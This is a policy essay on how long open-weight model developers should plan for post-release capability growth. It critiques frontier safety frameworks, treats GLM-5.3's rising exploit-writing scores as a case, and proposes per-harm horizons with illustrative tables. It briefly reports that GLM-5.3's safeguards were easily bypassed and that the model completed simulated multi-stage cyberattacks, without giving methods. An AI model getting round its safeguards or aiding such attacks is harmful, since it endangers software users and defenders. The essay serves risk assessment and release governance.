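Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found vague commitments across the industry. They scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model stays the same. Every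 company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition a company would struggle to say how much later improvement is too much. The scores date from December 2025 and cover what companies promise, so actual practice could be better or worse.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues deal with open models more directly. They judge whether a model is too dangerous by considering four things together: where people will run it, who might misuse it, what capabilities fine-tuning could bring out, and how well society could withstand the harm. They set a lower threshold for open-weight models because publishing the weights widens the range of both settings and attackers. But they assess society's resilience "at the time of release", which leaves out later changes in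 defences and attackers' methods.

Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. A green model can go straight to full release, a yellow one needs restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished while the developer re-evaluates it. A model is green only if the remaining risk is acceptable for "both the base model and potential post-release modifications". That is the right requirement, but they don't say how many years of modifications to consider.

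The amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them warrant intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models "well below the frontier" need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance. This spares small projects a lot of work but is risky for a model that is behind today and easy to improve.

GLM-5.2 shows how quickly that can happen. It was the strongest open model for hacking in June 2026, but in Z.ai's tests it scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write exploits. Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design, and named the result GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Further training had closed more than half of the gap with Mythos 5 in two months.

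Z.ai has data, computing power and experience that few outsiders can match, and it could have built on GLM-5.2 without publishing it. But the jump shows how much more an expert team could get out of weights that anyone could download.

Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test after a material change in training data, post-training methods, design, tools or how they release the model. Developers make most of these changes themselves. Once weights are in circulation, someone else's discovery of a better method may matter more, and it is unclear whether that would trigger a new test. They also want the cumulative trend reviewed "periodically" but set no interval, so a review every five years would arguably comply.

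### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In a statement reproduced by traeai, the company said it was "taking a staged approach to release", with selected security partners testing the model in controlled settings first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

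The weights of GLM-5.3 came out on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence lets people modify the model and use it commercially. Organisations need a security review only if they have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service. The review requirement might slow down a large cloud company, but a criminal group would ignore it.

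Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to find some problems and begin some repairs. It was short compared with the lag between open and closed models at hacking, which AISI found to be four to seven months. If defenders already had that long to prepare, the delay added roughly a tenth to their time.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, which they recommend for yellow models. Z.ai, the model's developer, is also a co-author of their framework. But if everyone eventually gets the weights, staging only delays the risk a little, unless defenders have repaired their software or the developer has made the model safer. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues could still easily bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Axios reports that Z.ai had acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use the weights.

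In late October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The two weeks of testing with partners had ended two months earlier, and GLM-5.3 was apparently still ahead of other open models.

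### What simple rules get wrong

A developer could pick a fixed period, such as two years. Outsiders can easily check whether the developer planned for that long, and the developer can't shorten the period by making convenient forecasts about its rivals. But no single number suits both a hacking skill that another open model may match within months and knowledge of pathogens that could stay useful for decades. The fact that people use a popular language model for about two years is a poor reason to choose that period.

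Planning only until a newer open model surpasses the old one fits the idea of marginal risk better. The main weakness of this rule is that an improved old model can retake the lead. CAISI found that Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, was ahead of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3, built from GLM-5.2's weights, then beat Kimi K3 by 22 points in Z.ai's tests. A developer who stopped counting GLM-5.2's later improvement when Kimi K3 took the lead would have missed that. The rule also fails if later models lack the harmful skill, or if no stronger open model appears.

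An indefinite horizon accounts for the fact that nobody can recall the weights. However, no margin is large enough to cover unlimited time and money, and a future team could spend even more on an old model than Cursor did on Kimi K2.5. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the release of almost every capable model, including many that newer ones would soon have made irrelevant. Developers also couldn't test whether they had complied, because they can't run experiments with training methods that don't exist yet.

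### A separate horizon for each harm

A better rule would base the horizon on the harm and the person causing it. The version below combines the evidence on supersession, use and misuse. It is not an existing standard, and its numbers are illustrative.

The developer estimates two dates for each harm and type of user. The first is when another open model will do the task better than the old model's improved versions, on a budget that user can afford. The second is when defences will have made the capability useless. The horizon ends at the earlier date. If the developer can't justify an estimate of either, it uses a long default, such as five years.

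The developer then checks that

score after fine-tuning + allowance for error + growth within the horizon < danger threshold

Suppose a model scores 70 in both hacking and biology after the developer's best attempt at fine-tuning, and serious danger begins at 100 in each.

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Score after fine-tuning | 70 | 70 |
| Allowance for error | 5 | 5 |
| Expected growth | 2 points a month | 8 points a year |
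| Horizon | 8 months | 5 years |
| Score to plan for | 91 | 115 |

The model passes for hacking and fails for biology, although its hacking ability improves three times as fast. A fixed one-year rule would pass it on both, with planned scores of 99 for hacking and 83 for biology. A fixed five-year rule would reject it on both, with a planned hacking score of 195, even though other open models would probably have overtaken the model long before then.

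Recently, a new open model has taken the lead in hacking about every three months or less. An eight-month horizon leaves time for the old model's improved versions to fall behind too, and allows for a late successor. The starting score matters as much as the horizon. A developer who tested GLM-5.2 only as released and added 2 points a month would have greatly underestimated its improvement, because further training added 30 points in two months. If developers fine-tune a model before testing it, the starting score includes much of the improvement from further training.

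Repairs can end the danger before a successor arrives. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws that no other open model can. If defenders halve the number every three months, about 63 are left after a year. If hospitals need a year to halve it, they still have 500 at that point. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching with a model at least as good as the attackers'. The horizon might end with repairs for a web browser that updates every week, but for a hospital it would more likely end when a successor arrives.

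In biology, nobody can protect people against every pathogen, and later open models may never learn the relevant knowledge if their developers filter it out. A developer therefore can't base the horizon on when defences will be in place or when newer open models will catch up. Five years is a judgement, chosen partly because nobody has yet seen how long a group willing to wait might keep a capable open model. Better defences could justify a shorter period. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks by companies that make DNA to order, but a developer shouldn't count on such checks until they work.

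A model that fails this test does not have to stay closed. If filtering its training data reduced its biology score after fine-tuning from 70 to 50, the planned score would be 95, and the developer could publish the model.

Growth forecasts matter much less for abusive images. People can customise an image model in minutes, so a developer should assume that they will almost immediately do whatever customising allows. The developer should then ask whether a customised version makes abusive images that existing models can't make as well or as cheaply. If it does, the horizon helps to estimate how much harm will follow, because each additional month brings more victims.

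Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have kept such an advantage for nine to 22 months. If 1,000 people a month used a model like that for abuse they could not otherwise commit, that would be 9,000 to 22,000 person-months of abuse. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the capability before release or not publish the model, because a safety margin does nothing to stop it.

### What a release report would state

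A developer could publish these estimates in a short report alongside the weights. The table shows a hypothetical report for a model that writes code, answers biology questions and makes images, planned for release at the start of January 2027.

| Harm and user | Successor expected | Margin runs until | Planned score (danger at 100) | If no successor comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, group with its own server | April 2027 | September 2027 | 91 | Could reach 100 in January 2028; re-test in September and warn defenders |
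| Hacking, person on a small budget | September 2027 | December 2027 | 97 | Same date; ask hosting companies to watch for misuse |
| Biology, well-funded group | No reliable date | January 2032 | 115 | Already assumed; filter the data or keep the weights private |
| Abusive images, person at home | October 2027 to November 2028 | No growth margin | Not applicable | Harm continues each month; remove the capability before release |

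The two hacking dates differ because the first successor may cost more to run. If it costs twice as much, and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a person on a small budget waits another four or five months to get the same capability at the old price.

The last column matters most if a forecast is wrong. A successor might be late because chips are scarce or a sponsor loses interest. EleutherAI, a non-profit that has developed open models, warned NTIA that their funding "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". Without a successor, the model in the hacking example reaches the danger threshold after 12.5 months ((100 − 75) / 2). A developer that expects a successor in three months therefore has some room for error, but it should still decide before release who will repeat the tests, who will pay for them and which defenders will get the results.

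Someone other than the developer should check the predicted dates, since a release is easier to justify if newer models are expected to surpass it soon. Outsiders could also compare the predictions in each report with what happened. If developers kept predicting successors within three months and the successors took eight, evaluators could require longer horizons for the next models.
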